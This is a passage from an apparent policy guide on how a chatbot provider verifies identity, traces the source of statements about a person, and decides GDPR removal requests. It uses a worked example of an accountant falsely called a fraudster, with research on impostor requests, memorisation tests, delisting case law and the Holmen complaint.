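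| Account login | The requester controls the account | None, but it excludes people without an account | A log entry, as long as the case file |
| Code sent to an email address | The requester can read that inbox | None; about a minute for the requester | The result, as long as the case file |
| Identity document | The requester has a document, or an image of one, in that name | 6 minutes, and a secure way to upload it | A note of the check; delete the copy at once |
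| Link to a public profile | Which person the requester claims to be | 3 minutes | The link, until the case closes |
| Agent's written authority | The person appointed the agent, if the signature is genuine | 10 minutes, including a message to the person | The authority, as long as the case file |
| Parent's proof of custody | The parent may act for the child | 10 minutes | A note; delete the certificate after the check |
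| Heir's proof of death and kinship | The requester's relation to the dead person | 15 minutes, and advice on national law | A note; delete the certificates after the check |

*Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right Of Access' Policies* (Di Martino, Meers et al., 2022) recommends that controllers verify a requester through an existing account if there is one. Failing that, they should send a code to an email address or phone number they already hold, and only as a last resort ask about details that outsiders don't know. A request from the right email address isn't enough, because an impostor can fake the sender. Lauradoux adds that a contact detail proves nothing if the controller first learned it from the request, which is a problem for chatbot providers. If Müller has never had an account, a code sent to the address on her form shows only that she will receive the reply.

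Identity documents are weaker evidence than they look. Lauradoux considers them secure only if the controller already knows the person's face or another biometric feature, meets the person, and has trained its staff to spot forgeries. A chatbot provider can meet only the last condition, at most. Under data protection law, requesters may also black out whatever the check doesn't need on a copy, such as the photo, nationality and serial number, which leaves a forger fewer details to get right. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Authentication for Data Subject Rights Enforcement* (2024) warns that a malicious actor could also misuse the copy to impersonate its owner.

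A link to a public profile mainly helps identify which person is meant. Anyone can copy the address of Müller's professional page, so the link alone doesn't show that she sent the request. She can show that by putting a short code from the provider on the page.

### Agents, parents and heirs

Most delisting requests come from the person affected, according to Google's *Right to be forgotten overview*, and anyone who writes for someone else must confirm that they are legally authorised. A provider can look up a lawyer in the bar's register, but commercial services that send requests for many clients are harder to assess. Lauradoux describes one that accepted a scanned passport and could then contact 1,400 controllers, so one good forgery would have been enough to send requests to all of them. The example provider therefore asks for the client's written authority instead of relying on the service's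 identity check, and if it already has a contact address for the client, it asks the client directly.

The right to request removal of a child's information belongs to the child. A parent normally acts for a six-year-old, but a sixteen-year-old may be able to make the request alone and may disagree with the parent about what to remove. If they disagree, the reviewer has to put the child's interests first. A separated parent may have no authority to act for the child.

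The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, and national laws differ on what heirs can demand. California's deletion platform for data brokers excludes requests on behalf of people who have died. But a statement about a dead person can concern a living one. If the chatbot said that Müller's late father had defrauded clients with her help, Müller could object in her own name, without proving that she is his heir.

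### Experiments with impostors

Researchers have tested identity checks mostly with access requests, in which an impostor asks for a copy of someone's data. The best-known early test is *GDPArrrrr* (Pavur and Knerr, 2019). With Knerr's consent, Pavur posed as her and emailed about 150 organisations from an address made to look like hers. He started with public information and added whatever the first replies revealed. Slightly more than half of the organisations held data about her, and about a quarter of these sent sensitive data without checking who was asking. One company supplied her US Social Security number. A British rail operator first asked for a copy of her passport, then agreed to accept a postmarked envelope. About 3% misread the letter as a deletion request and deleted her account without any check. These percentages are rough because there was only one victim and the researchers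 picked the organisations without a strict method. In *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure* (2016), published before the GDPR applied, a quarter of website owners also answered an impostor.

Bufalieri and colleagues ran a larger test in *GDPR* (2020). By Lauradoux's count, 58 of the 334 organisations they wrote to released data without verification. In one part of the study, 19 organisations sent the victim's data to a fake address. At least ten of them had first replied that they had no data linked to that address, but sent the data after the impostor explained that the request was about a different one.

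Some organisations keep sending data to impostors even after being told how to fix their checks. In 2019 Di Martino and others obtained data from 15 of the 41 organisations they contacted, and told those 15 how to fix the problem. Two years later they wrote again to 40 of the organisations, this time by registered letter, in the names of five university employees who had agreed to take part. They enclosed a doctored photocopy of an identity card and claimed that the person's usual email address no longer worked. Seventeen organisations sent data to the fake address, including eight that had also released data in 2019. One had insisted on a login, but when the researchers tried to withdraw the request, it offered to send the data anyway. The pandemic may have made staff easier to fool, but the result suggests that a written policy does little if employees can waive it for a plausible excuse.

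The opposite error, turning away the right person, has had less attention. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one researcher sent genuine access requests to 454 data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. Seventeen brokers asked for an official identity document, 16 for all or part of a Social Security number, and five for a selfie. Of the 259 that eventually answered, 14 (about 5%) said they couldn't verify the researcher's identity. Seven of these refusals arrived almost instantly, with no request for further evidence. Most brokers that answered held no data about the researcher, so some of the 14 may have had nothing to compare the researcher's details with.

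Van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026, *Let My Data Go*) sent 322 deletion requests in the name of an invented man. About eight brokers confirmed that they had deleted his data, though they cannot have matched him to a record.

### Which Mia Müller the answer describes

A chatbot provider usually has no file on a requester to check their details against, as a data broker does, but it has the disputed answer. In Müller's case the town and the occupation fit her, and readers who know her will assume the conviction is hers too. The answer therefore concerns her even if the person convicted turns out to be a Mia Müller in Rostock.

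Suppose instead that the chatbot had described a dentist in Rostock who was convicted of fraud. Only the name in that answer fits the accountant. Removing the answer could hide a true statement about someone else, and blocking the name would affect every Mia Müller. She may still have a complaint if the chatbot gives this answer to people who ask about the accountant in Kassel, because it then says that she was convicted, so the reviewer needs the question as well as the answer.

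Search Engine Watch's *Google Launches Search Removal Request Form* (2014) reports that Google's first delisting form, in 2014, required people to explain why the linked page was about them if that wasn't clear. The extra details that the CNIL wants providers to suggest to requesters can also distinguish people with the same name. The example provider asks for a town, an occupation and, if possible, a web page that is certainly about the requester. It asks for a date of birth only if the answer or its source contains one, because otherwise there is nothing to compare it with. For the image generator, a photo may be more useful than any of these.

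None of this shows who sent the request, because an impostor can also read the chatbot's answer and copy "Kassel" and "accountant" into the form.

### Impostors who want true information hidden

An impostor who sends a removal request usually wants to stop other people from reading something. Consumerist's *Google Launches Forget-Me Form For EU Users Who Want Search Data Removed* (2014) reports that Google required photo identification in 2014 because it often received fraudulent requests from people who impersonated others, wanted to harm competitors, or tried to suppress legal information. A rival accountant could pose as Müller and ask the chatbot's provider to stop mentioning her practice. Müller might lose clients for months before anyone told her that the chatbot no longer mentioned it. Lauradoux describes a more dangerous version, in which a government forges a dissident's passport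 and has the dissident's blog erased.

Former partners are a more ordinary threat and can pass checks that would stop a stranger. One data protection officer told Di Martino and colleagues about a divorce in which one spouse had used access requests to get information about the other. A former husband may know Müller's date of birth and old addresses, and may be able to answer her phone. If the provider has an account address for her, it can send a notice there before it hides anything that seems true. If not, it can write to the contact address on her firm's website.

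It is unclear how common such requests are. Google's statement gave no number, and another officer in the same interviews had seen no signs of abuse, only requesters who stopped replying when asked for proof. An identity check also doesn't screen out a request from the real Mia Müller to hide a conviction that did happen, so the reviewer has to address that when deciding whether to grant it.

### How strict the check should be

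Suppose all 6,000 monthly messages are removal requests, leaving aside the misdirected mail in the staffing estimate, and impostors send 120 of them. The provider's check catches 108. It also wrongly refuses 3% of the 5,880 genuine requesters, or 176 people. Some of them changed their surname when they married, and others have lost access to an old email account. Another 716 genuine requests stay incomplete because the sender never supplies missing information, such as details showing which person the answer describes. The remaining 5,000 requests go forward, including 12 fraudulent ones.

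The check stops 284 requests as suspicious, of which 108 are fraudulent and 176 (62%) are genuine. Genuine requesters are so numerous that even a small error rate among them stops more requests than catching nearly all the fraud does. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of fraud, and the provider should tell the person what other proof they could send.

The provider could choose a lighter or a stricter check:

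| Check (all figures assumed) | Impostors caught | Impostors who get through | Genuine people wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 84 | 36 | 59 |
| Current | 108 | 12 | 176 |
| Stricter | 117 | 3 | 470 |

Moving from the lighter check to the current one catches 24 more impostors but refuses 117 more genuine people, or about five for each additional impostor caught. Moving from the current check to the stricter one catches nine more impostors and refuses another 294 genuine people, or about 33 for each. The stricter check is worth using only if one successful fraud does more than about 33 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal.

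How strictly a provider should check identity depends on what the requester is asking for. If the provider sends Müller's chat logs to an impostor, it cannot take them back, and they may contain things she has told no one else. If it deletes her account at an impostor's request, she may lose the contents for good. A strict check suits both cases and excludes few people, because account holders can usually log in. But if an impostor gets the provider to block a false statement that Müller committed fraud, she loses nothing and is probably better off. Refusing her own request because she didn't send a passport copy would leave the accusation in place. Hiding a true statement falls between these cases, since the provider can restore it once somebody notices.

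California already requires different checks for different requests. A business must verify a person who asks for deletion, but must not verify one who only wants to stop the sale of their data. According to van Kempen and colleagues, the state's privacy agency fined Ford $375,703 in 2026 for excessive checks on such opt-outs, and 22% of the brokers in their study still carried out excessive checks. For access requests, a business must match two reliable details before it reveals which categories of data it holds. To release the data themselves, it must match three and obtain a signed declaration. It may demand a notarised statement only if it pays for the notary.

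The example provider also chooses its checks according to the remedy requested. It gives out or deletes chat logs only after the requester logs in or enters a code sent to the registered address. For a false statement, it confirms that the requester can receive email and that the details in the model's answer match the requester. For a request to hide something that appears to be true, it sends a notice to any contact address it can find for the person the information is about, and asks for an identity document only if the reviewer can write down a specific reason to doubt the requester's identity.

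## Finding where the system gets its statements about a person

The example provider now has 5,000 verified requests a month. For each one, it has to find out which part of the system produced the statement, because each part needs a different remedy.

The quickest check is to look at the original chat. If Müller sent a link to it and the provider still has the log, the log may show which pages the software fetched and whether the account's memory was on. Without a log, the reviewer has to get the system to make the statement again.

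### Reproducing the answer

The CNIL recommends that developers of generative AI set up a procedure for querying their models about a person, for instance with a list of carefully selected prompts. A provider needs such a list in addition to the prompts it asks requesters for. A requester's own prompt has already produced the statement at least once, but some requesters only heard about an answer from somebody else and may not be able to supply the prompt.

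The example provider's reviewers work through five steps, with software doing the repetitive part:

1. Put the requester's exact prompt to the same product in a new chat, from a test account without memory.
2. Repeat it with retrieval switched off.
3. Repeat both steps with the prompts on the provider's list, in every language that readers are likely to use.
4. Search the training corpus, if the provider still holds it, for pages about the person.
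5. Record the likely source, the prompts, the model version, the settings, the time, the number of tries, and a copy of any page that the software fetched.

*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping most of these details, because a chatbot that searches the web may answer the same prompt differently next week.

The third step is needed because small changes in a prompt's style, or translating it, can change what a model outputs. Müller typed only her name. Her clients are more likely to ask "Can I trust Mia Müller in Kassel with my tax return?", and they will ask in German. The reviewer may also try "Was Mia Müller convicted of fraud?", but should count those answers separately, since the question may make a "yes" more likely.

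The CNIL also mentions asking the model to complete a passage from a page about the person. This test is much more aggressive than an ordinary question. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, gave three models either the first 50 tokens of training documents or ordinary sentences that were not in the training data. By one measure, the document openings produced 4 to 57 times as much near-verbatim training text. If the model completes a newspaper article about Müller, the weights hold that passage, but people who type in her name may never see it.

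### How many tries are enough

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may bring up the conviction once and then leave it out nine times. Suppose the statement appears in a share p of answers. A single answer omits it with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, n answers in a row omit it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

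1 − (1 − p)^n

For the reviewer to have a 95% chance of seeing the statement at least once in n tries, (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05, where p is the chance that a single try produces it. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). With p = 2%, n must be at least 148.3, so the reviewer needs 149 tries.

| Share of answers with the statement | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
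| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, apply the same formula to memorised training text. They also show why a reviewer shouldn't turn off the randomness to get repeatable results. In one of their examples, the model missed a memorised passage when it always picked the most probable next token, because the correct token ranked second at one point. Repeating that test would have given the same result. With ordinary random sampling, the model produced the whole passage in 16.2% of tries, so seventeen tries would have had a 95% chance of revealing it.

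The formula also gives an upper limit on the rate when the statement never appears in n tries. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody had during a trial. After 20 answers without the statement, the rate could still be about 15%, or roughly one reader in seven. After 149 such answers, the limit is 2%.

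These limits hold only for the prompts the reviewer tried, and only if each try starts a new chat and the system doesn't replay a stored answer. Spreading the tries over several prompts makes sense. Suppose nine out of ten prompts never lead the system to mention the conviction, and the tenth does so one time in five. Trying each prompt 15 times gives the reviewer a 96% chance of seeing it, but trying one of the other nine 150 times would find nothing.

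Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no general threshold, because the acceptable risk depends on the information. The example provider uses 2%, an assumed threshold, and would choose a lower one for information such as the address of a person in hiding.

### Separating retrieval from the weights

If the statement does not appear in 149 tries with retrieval off, the reviewer can attribute it to a fetched page or to the model's misreading of one. If it still appears, the weights can produce it without retrieval, though a fetched page may also contain it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that when a model's memory and the retrieved text agree, nobody can tell from the answer which one the model used. This matters less for a removal request than it might seem, because the provider has to deal with both anyway.

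When the reviewer does need to know whether a statement comes from the retrieved page or the model's weights, they can use substitution, the method behind the tests in *Cited but Unused* (2026). This means changing a detail in the retrieved text and checking whether the answer changes too. For example, the reviewer could change the year of the conviction from 2019 to 2016 in a test copy of the page about Müller. If the chatbot's answer changes to 2016, the date came from the page. If the answer is still 2019, the date probably came from the weights.

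The links under a chatbot's answer are weaker evidence. *Cited but Unused* refers to an analysis by van Dort and Heuss of one fairly small model, which used crude rules of thumb to produce citations alongside its answer. The chatbot's own account of where it got the sentence is no better. *Context or Knowledge* (2026), which studies such replies, cites earlier findings that a model's explanation of its answer may not reveal how it reached that answer.

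A provider can also use the model's internal activity to trace a statement's source. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could determine from this activity whether an answer came from the supplied text or from the model's weights. The experiments used Wikipedia passages, so a provider would need to test the method on people who appear on only a few web pages.

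If the statement appears only in the account where someone first saw it, it probably came from that account's memory or from earlier in the chat. For example, a neighbour using that account may have told the chatbot a rumour months ago.

### Searching the training corpus

If the provider still has its training data, the CNIL says it may be useful to search it for the person before testing whether the model retained anything about them. The pages the provider finds can help it decide what to ask the model. If the provider no longer has the data, it can use what it knows about the kinds of sources to guess what the model may have learned. When there is too much scraped text to search by keyword, the CNIL suggests indexing the web addresses and asking requesters which pages concern them.

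Full-text search is possible even at this scale. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the 4.6 trillion tokens of an open model's training data in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so software can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. It then picks out long, unusual passages of the answer that occur word for word in the corpus and shows up to ten documents for each. Most of the computation goes into building the index. Barmina and colleagues used 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to index a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens, and the index took up 52 terabytes. Each corpus of that size would take about three days to index on a thousand processor cores.

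However, Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as the cause of an answer. The words "was convicted of fraud in 2019" will match pages about many people, and the name "Mia Müller" will match pages about other people with that name. A search can also miss the real source, since chatbots mostly paraphrase. When Barmina and colleagues used ordinary sentences as prompts, the longest passage an answer shared with the training data averaged only 13 to 18 tokens. The reviewer should therefore search for the name together with "Kassel", "Steuerberaterin" or "Betrug", and read the results.

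Researchers can in principle use influence functions to calculate how much each training document contributed to an answer, but Liu and colleagues consider this intractable for trillions of tokens.

Often the statement will have no source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and derives a minimum error rate from the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but Müller is on only a handful of pages, so models have little information about her and may make things up.

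The reviewer can then record one of these results:

| With retrieval | Without retrieval | Corpus | Likely source to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears | Disappears | Any result | A fetched page, or a misreading of it |
| Appears | Appears | Pages about the person make the claim | Weights, probably learned from those pages |
| Appears | Appears | No page makes the claim | Weights, probably inferred or invented |
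| Only in one account | Only in one account | Any result | Memory or earlier conversation |
| Never appears | Never appears | Any result | Unknown |

### WikiMem: measuring what the weights associate with a name

A provider can learn what the chatbot tells people by questioning it repeatedly. If the provider can read the model's probabilities, it can also test directly how strongly the weights connect a name with a fact. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) presents a method and dataset for this, called WikiMem, developed because unlearning methods assume somebody already knows what the model should forget.

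WikiMem breaks personal information into triples of a person, a property and a value, such as "Mia Müller, occupation, accountant". It covers 243 properties from Wikidata, the public database related to Wikipedia, ranging from hair colour to "convicted of". It has several test sentences for each property, over 5,000 in all, so that the result does not depend on one wording. It also supplies 100 false alternatives for each property, so the model has to score "Mia Müller's profession is accountant" against the same sentence with "nurse", "carpenter" and so on.

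The score starts from the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For each token in the sentence, one takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it after the preceding tokens, adds these up and reverses the sign. A low NLL means that the sentence hardly surprises the model. But a model may find "nurse" less surprising than "accountant" for almost any woman, which has nothing to do with Müller. Staufer therefore calibrates the score:

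score = [NLL(this person) − NLL(Mia Müller)] − α × [NLL(this person) − average NLL(similar names)]

Each NLL here is for the same sentence and value with a different subject. The first bracket measures how much more readily the model accepts "accountant" for Mia Müller than for an unspecified person. The second subtracts whatever scrambled versions of her name, such as "Mai Mülrel", achieve as well. Here is an example with assumed numbers and α = 1, the value Staufer used:

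| Subject of the sentence | NLL with "accountant" | NLL with "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| This person | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| Mia Müller | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| Similar names, average | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Calibrated score | 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2 | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 |

"Nurse" has the lower NLL for Müller, but "accountant" scores higher after calibration. With α = 1, the "this person" terms cancel out, and the score is the similar names' average NLL minus Müller's own (13.2 − 11.0 = 2.2). The score therefore depends heavily on which similar names are chosen.

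WikiMem counts a fact as memorised if a true value ranks first among the candidates. It also reports a strength, which is how many standard deviations the true value's lead over the highest-ranked false candidate is from the typical gap.

Staufer tested 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, on 200 people from Wikidata. Half had a large web presence and half a small one. The test covered occupation, languages, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship, each in 11 wordings. Three of the models show the range:

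| Model | Average rate, well-known people | Average rate, lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with nothing memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

Larger models did not always memorise more facts, but the memorisation tended to be stronger. Mistral-Small was an exception in both size and results, and Staufer suspects its developers filtered or deduplicated the training data.

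These rates depend heavily on how one counts. Staufer describes the count as strict, with a fact counted as memorised only if all 11 wordings succeed, but the paper also calls the rate a percentage of wordings, which would be less strict. If one successful wording is enough, LLaMA 3.1-8B's rate is above 80% for every property among the well-known people. This lenient count seems more relevant to a removal request, because Müller is harmed if any normal question brings up the conviction.

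The example provider can also use the method for false statements, by entering "fraud" as the value to test and "theft" or "arson" as alternatives. The result would need careful reading because the false alternatives aren't equally difficult, some Wikidata phrases make awkward sentences, and the tests were in English only. Even the lesser-known people in the tests had Wikidata entries, while Müller has none. Adding facts about a person to the test sentence, which should help with namesakes, lowered the measured memorisation in every model.

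### LMP2: the same test from outside

People who make removal requests cannot read a commercial model's probabilities for sentences of their choice. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) therefore adapts WikiMem into LMP2, a browser tool that works through the interfaces companies sell to developers. The tool gives the model a sentence that ends in a two-character fragment, such as "Mia Müller's occupation is ac", and asks it to repair the ending. It tries up to five wordings for each property, and ends each wording with the first two characters of every true value and with 20 random pairs of characters, so a property with one true value takes up to 105 queries. The tool then shows the strongest completions and how far they agreed, which it reports as "confidence".

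The researchers first compared 100 famous people with 100 invented names on eight models. Confidence was generally higher for the famous people, as expected if the tool detects real associations. Models could also give wrong answers with high confidence, such as calling people "ambidextrous" or starting their phone numbers with "+1". A removal team can use invented names as a control. If the chatbot also says that invented accountants in Kassel were convicted of fraud, the problem isn't specific to Müller.

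In a survey of 155 EU residents, 60% wanted to use such a tool. Another 303 tried it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, each choosing three of 50 properties. The model's first guess was correct 45% of the time. For 11 of the properties, it was correct for at least 60% of the people who checked them.

| Property | People who checked it | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
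| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |

The 11 properties are less alarming than they sound. They include the number of people the participant has killed, which eight participants checked, and awards received, which three checked. The tool also gives the model a hint by always including the true answer's first two letters among the fragments. The random pairs always contain a vowel, so "bl" for blue eyes could come only from a participant's own answer. Staufer and Morehouse argue that the model can't simply have guessed the most common eye colour, because it did well on blue eyes too. The hint may explain part of that success, although the tool subtracts what the model would answer about an unspecified person. A stranger asking open questions would probably get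 fewer correct answers.

Even without a hint, a correct answer need not come from data about the person. A model can correctly infer from the name "Mia Müller" that she is a woman who speaks German without having seen a page about her. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50% accuracy, against 28% for the others. There is also some sign of memorisation, since accuracy was 61% for details that people had seen or put online and 32% for the rest. The best clue to whether a model memorised an individual answer is how hard the answer would be to guess. GPT-4o was usually right about famous people's full dates of birth, which chance can hardly explain. Likewise, "accountant in Kassel" is much stronger evidence of a source than "speaks German". Staufer and colleagues conclude that such tests can show that a model associates a detail with a name,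 but not where the association came from.

In the survey, 72% of participants said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them, although participants considered only 4% of the answers they saw a privacy violation. Saying yes in a survey is easier than filing a request, so the figure doesn't predict how many people will file one. But it suggests that people want this control even when a particular answer doesn't bother them. Some people will send LMP2 results as evidence. A reviewer should treat these as useful prompts to try, because an answer to a broken sentence doesn't show that the chatbot tells its users the same thing.

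### The 5,000 requests

We assume that the provider reproduces the disputed statement in 3,500 of the 5,000 cases. In 1,400 of these, the statement disappears when retrieval is turned off, and in the other 2,100 the model still produces it from its weights alone. Those 2,100 statements include inventions and lucky guesses as well as memorised facts.

The testing is affordable. Suppose the software needs 20 tries to confirm a statement that does appear and otherwise runs all 149 tries, both with and without retrieval. The provider then generates about 770,000 answers a month, which would cost about 7,700 euros if each answer costs one cent.

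In the other 1,500 cases, the statement never appeared. The provider may have updated the model since, or a web page may have changed. The answer may have depended on a long conversation that the requester didn't send, or the statement may appear rarely. Of every 1,000 statements that appear in 2% of answers, the test misses about 50. A shared link to the original chat still proves that the system made the statement, even if the system doesn't repeat it.

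The provider therefore should not tell these 1,500 people that it holds nothing about them. If it still holds training data about them, the CNIL recommends confirming that it used the data and that the model may have retained some. A reply could read:

> Between 6 and 9 March we asked our chatbot about you 298 times, half of them with web search off. We used your question and nine others, in German and English. The statement you reported did not appear. It may still appear in rare cases or in answers to other questions. Our training data include four pages that seem to be about you, and the model may have retained information from them. If you see the statement again, you can send us a link or a screenshot and we will repeat the tests.

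The letter also has to include what the provider will do about the four pages, because a request like Müller's, "delete everything you have about me", covers them whether or not the chatbot repeats the mistake.

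## Deciding requests and ordering the queue

The example provider has reproduced the disputed statement in 3,500 cases this month and has a likely source for each one. It now has to decide whether to grant each request and which cases are urgent. Search engine operators have made such decisions since 2014, so courts and regulators wrote most of the existing criteria for search links.

### The rules for search engines

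In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) reasoned that a search for a person's name gives any internet user a structured overview of that person's life, an intrusion that the search engine's economic interest alone cannot justify. The person's rights also generally outweigh internet users' interest in finding the information. The balance can shift if the information is not very sensitive or the public has a strong interest in it, especially when the person plays a role in public life. The Court rejected Google's argument that people should complain to the website instead, partly because a link in the search results for someone's name can intrude on their privacy more than the page itself does.

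*GC and Others* (2019) concerned four people, including a politician under judicial investigation and someone sentenced for sexually assaulting minors. According to the CJEU's *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data* (2019), a search engine that receives a request about sensitive data, such as health or religion, must check whether the link is strictly necessary for users' freedom of information. It has more room to refuse if the person clearly made the data public. For old criminal proceedings, it must consider the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time that has passed, the person's public role and past conduct, and the current effect on them. Even if it may keep a link to an outdated report, it must rank pages showing the current legal position first.

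Two managers of investment companies brought *TU and RE v Google* over articles they considered false. According to the CJEU's summary of the ruling in *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), freedom of information no longer counts once a significant part of the content proves inaccurate. The requester must show that the inaccuracy is manifest, but needs only evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, not a judgment against the publisher. The search engine does not have to investigate, and it may keep the link if the evidence leaves the matter unclear.

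Before the GDPR, people needed "compelling" grounds to object. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) point out that the burden of proof has since reversed. If someone now objects to a link because it hurts their job applications, for instance, the search engine needs compelling grounds to keep it.

The example provider turns these rules into a procedure for its reviewers:

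1. Write the disputed claim as one plain sentence, such as "Mia Müller of Kassel was convicted of fraud in 2019".
2. Check whether it is false. If a significant part is, grant the request without any balancing.
3. If the claim is true but sensitive, or concerns a criminal offence, keep it only if users' freedom of information strictly requires it.
4. For any other true claim, look for a compelling reason to keep it. Consider the person's public role, the claim's connection with that role, its age and source, and the harm it does. If no compelling reason turns up, grant the request.
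5. Choose the narrowest remedy that solves the problem. Adding that an appeal court overturned a conviction may be enough.
6. Write down the deciding reason in words that can go into the reply.

### OpenAI's nine factors

OpenAI publishes nine factors that it may consider when it reviews a removal request. They closely follow the criteria for search engines, with some differences.

| OpenAI's factor | Difference from the rules for search engines |
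|---|---|
| Role in public life | None of substance |
| Accuracy | Clear errors "may weigh in favour of removal"; under *TU and RE* they decide the matter |
| Ongoing relevance | None of substance |
| Sensitivity | More weight for sensitive data, but no test of strict necessity |
| Public interest | Expressly includes helping users to assess professional services |
| Impact on the individual | None of substance |
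| Official sources | None of substance |
| Convictions, allegations and misconduct | No stated duty to give the current legal position |
| Children | None of substance |

OpenAI treats no single factor as decisive, although one heavily weighted factor may outweigh several others. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, took the same approach to its 13 criteria for delisting in *Guidelines on the implementation of the Court of Justice* (2014). The guidelines predate *TU and RE* by eight years, and a provider that still only weighs falsehood against the public interest is applying an outdated test. OpenAI also doesn't mention who bears the burden of proof after an objection.

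### What Google's decisions show

Google's staff have published the best figures on how such criteria work in practice. In *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019) analysed 3.2 million URLs that people had asked Google to delist. Google delisted 44.5% of them. From 2016 on, reviewers also recorded what each page was about.

| Content of the page | URLs requested | Share delisted |
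|---|---|---|
| Political activities or platform | 48,784 | 3.4% |
| Professional wrongdoing | 115,438 | 19.5% |
| Professional information | 331,693 | 20.7% |
| Posts by the requester | 127,130 | 34.4% |
| Crime | 119,318 | 48.2% |
| Sensitive information, such as health | 34,530 | 92.6% |
| Personal information, such as a home address | 106,996 | 96.8% |

Google's delisting rate also varied by type of requester. It delisted 77.2% of the URLs that minors asked it to delist, 46.5% for private individuals and 13.2% for politicians and officials.

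A provider could write simple rules for the two ends of the table. Granting every request about a home address would match Google's decisions 97% of the time, and so would refusing every request about politics. For crime, either rule would disagree with Google in about half the cases, so reviewers' time is better spent there.

These rates don't show that Google treated similar cases alike. Two reviewers could each approve 48% of crime cases and still disagree about many of them. To measure consistency, a provider has to audit the process by giving the same case to two people. Differences between groups can also mislead. Delisting rates ranged from 25% to 53% by country, but Italian and British requesters complained about news articles far more often than French and German requesters did, and Google was less willing to delist news.

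If Müller's conviction were real, her request would probably fail. The Article 29 Working Party considers that members of regulated professions usually play a role in public life, and tax accountancy is a regulated profession in Germany. People choosing an accountant have good reason to know about a fraud conviction from 2019.

### Where the comparison with search fails

A reviewer handling a removal request for a search engine judges a link to a page that somebody else wrote. The EDPB's guidelines note that search engines "do not produce or present information", whereas a chatbot does both. If a newspaper is wrong, its publisher can answer for the error, but a sentence that the model made up has no other publisher to answer for it.

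The chatbot may also word the claim differently each time someone asks. On Monday it tells a user that Müller "was convicted of fraud", and on Tuesday that she "has had legal trouble over clients' money". A decision about Monday's wording wouldn't cover Tuesday's, so the reviewer has to decide about the claim itself. It also helps to note what the decision doesn't cover. If Müller gave a talk on preventing fraud, for example, the chatbot should still be able to mention it.

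Delisting affects only searches for the person's name. A chatbot can name Müller in reply to "Which accountants in Kassel have been convicted of fraud?", although nobody typed her name. If the claim is false, the provider has to stop this answer too. If it is true but old, the provider could follow the delisting approach and remove it only from answers to questions that name her.

Chatbot answers also lack context. *TU and RE* involved photos shown as thumbnails in search results, and the CJEU required Google to assess them separately from the articles they came from, because users saw them without the surrounding text. A chatbot may similarly mention a conviction but leave out its date or a successful appeal. A newspaper's right to keep an article online therefore doesn't settle whether a chatbot may repeat one claim from it.

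One advantage of a chatbot is that it can mention an acquittal in the same sentence as the charge, while a search engine can only move the page about the acquittal to the top of the results, and people may still not read it.

### False statements and the Holmen complaint

A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025), it answered that he had received a 21-year prison sentence for murdering two of his sons and trying to kill a third. The story was invented but included details that resembled his real life.

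noyb (2025) filed a complaint for Holmen with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025. It accuses OpenAI of violating Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT’s defamatory AI hallucinations*, noyb also rejects the defence that ChatGPT warns users about possible mistakes, since a small disclaimer doesn't entitle a company to spread false information.

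Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads the case. noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing, and the latest entry in its log dates from 30 June 2025. ChatGPT has since stopped producing the accusation. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributes this to the chatbot's new access to web search. If so, the weights might still produce the accusation with search switched off.

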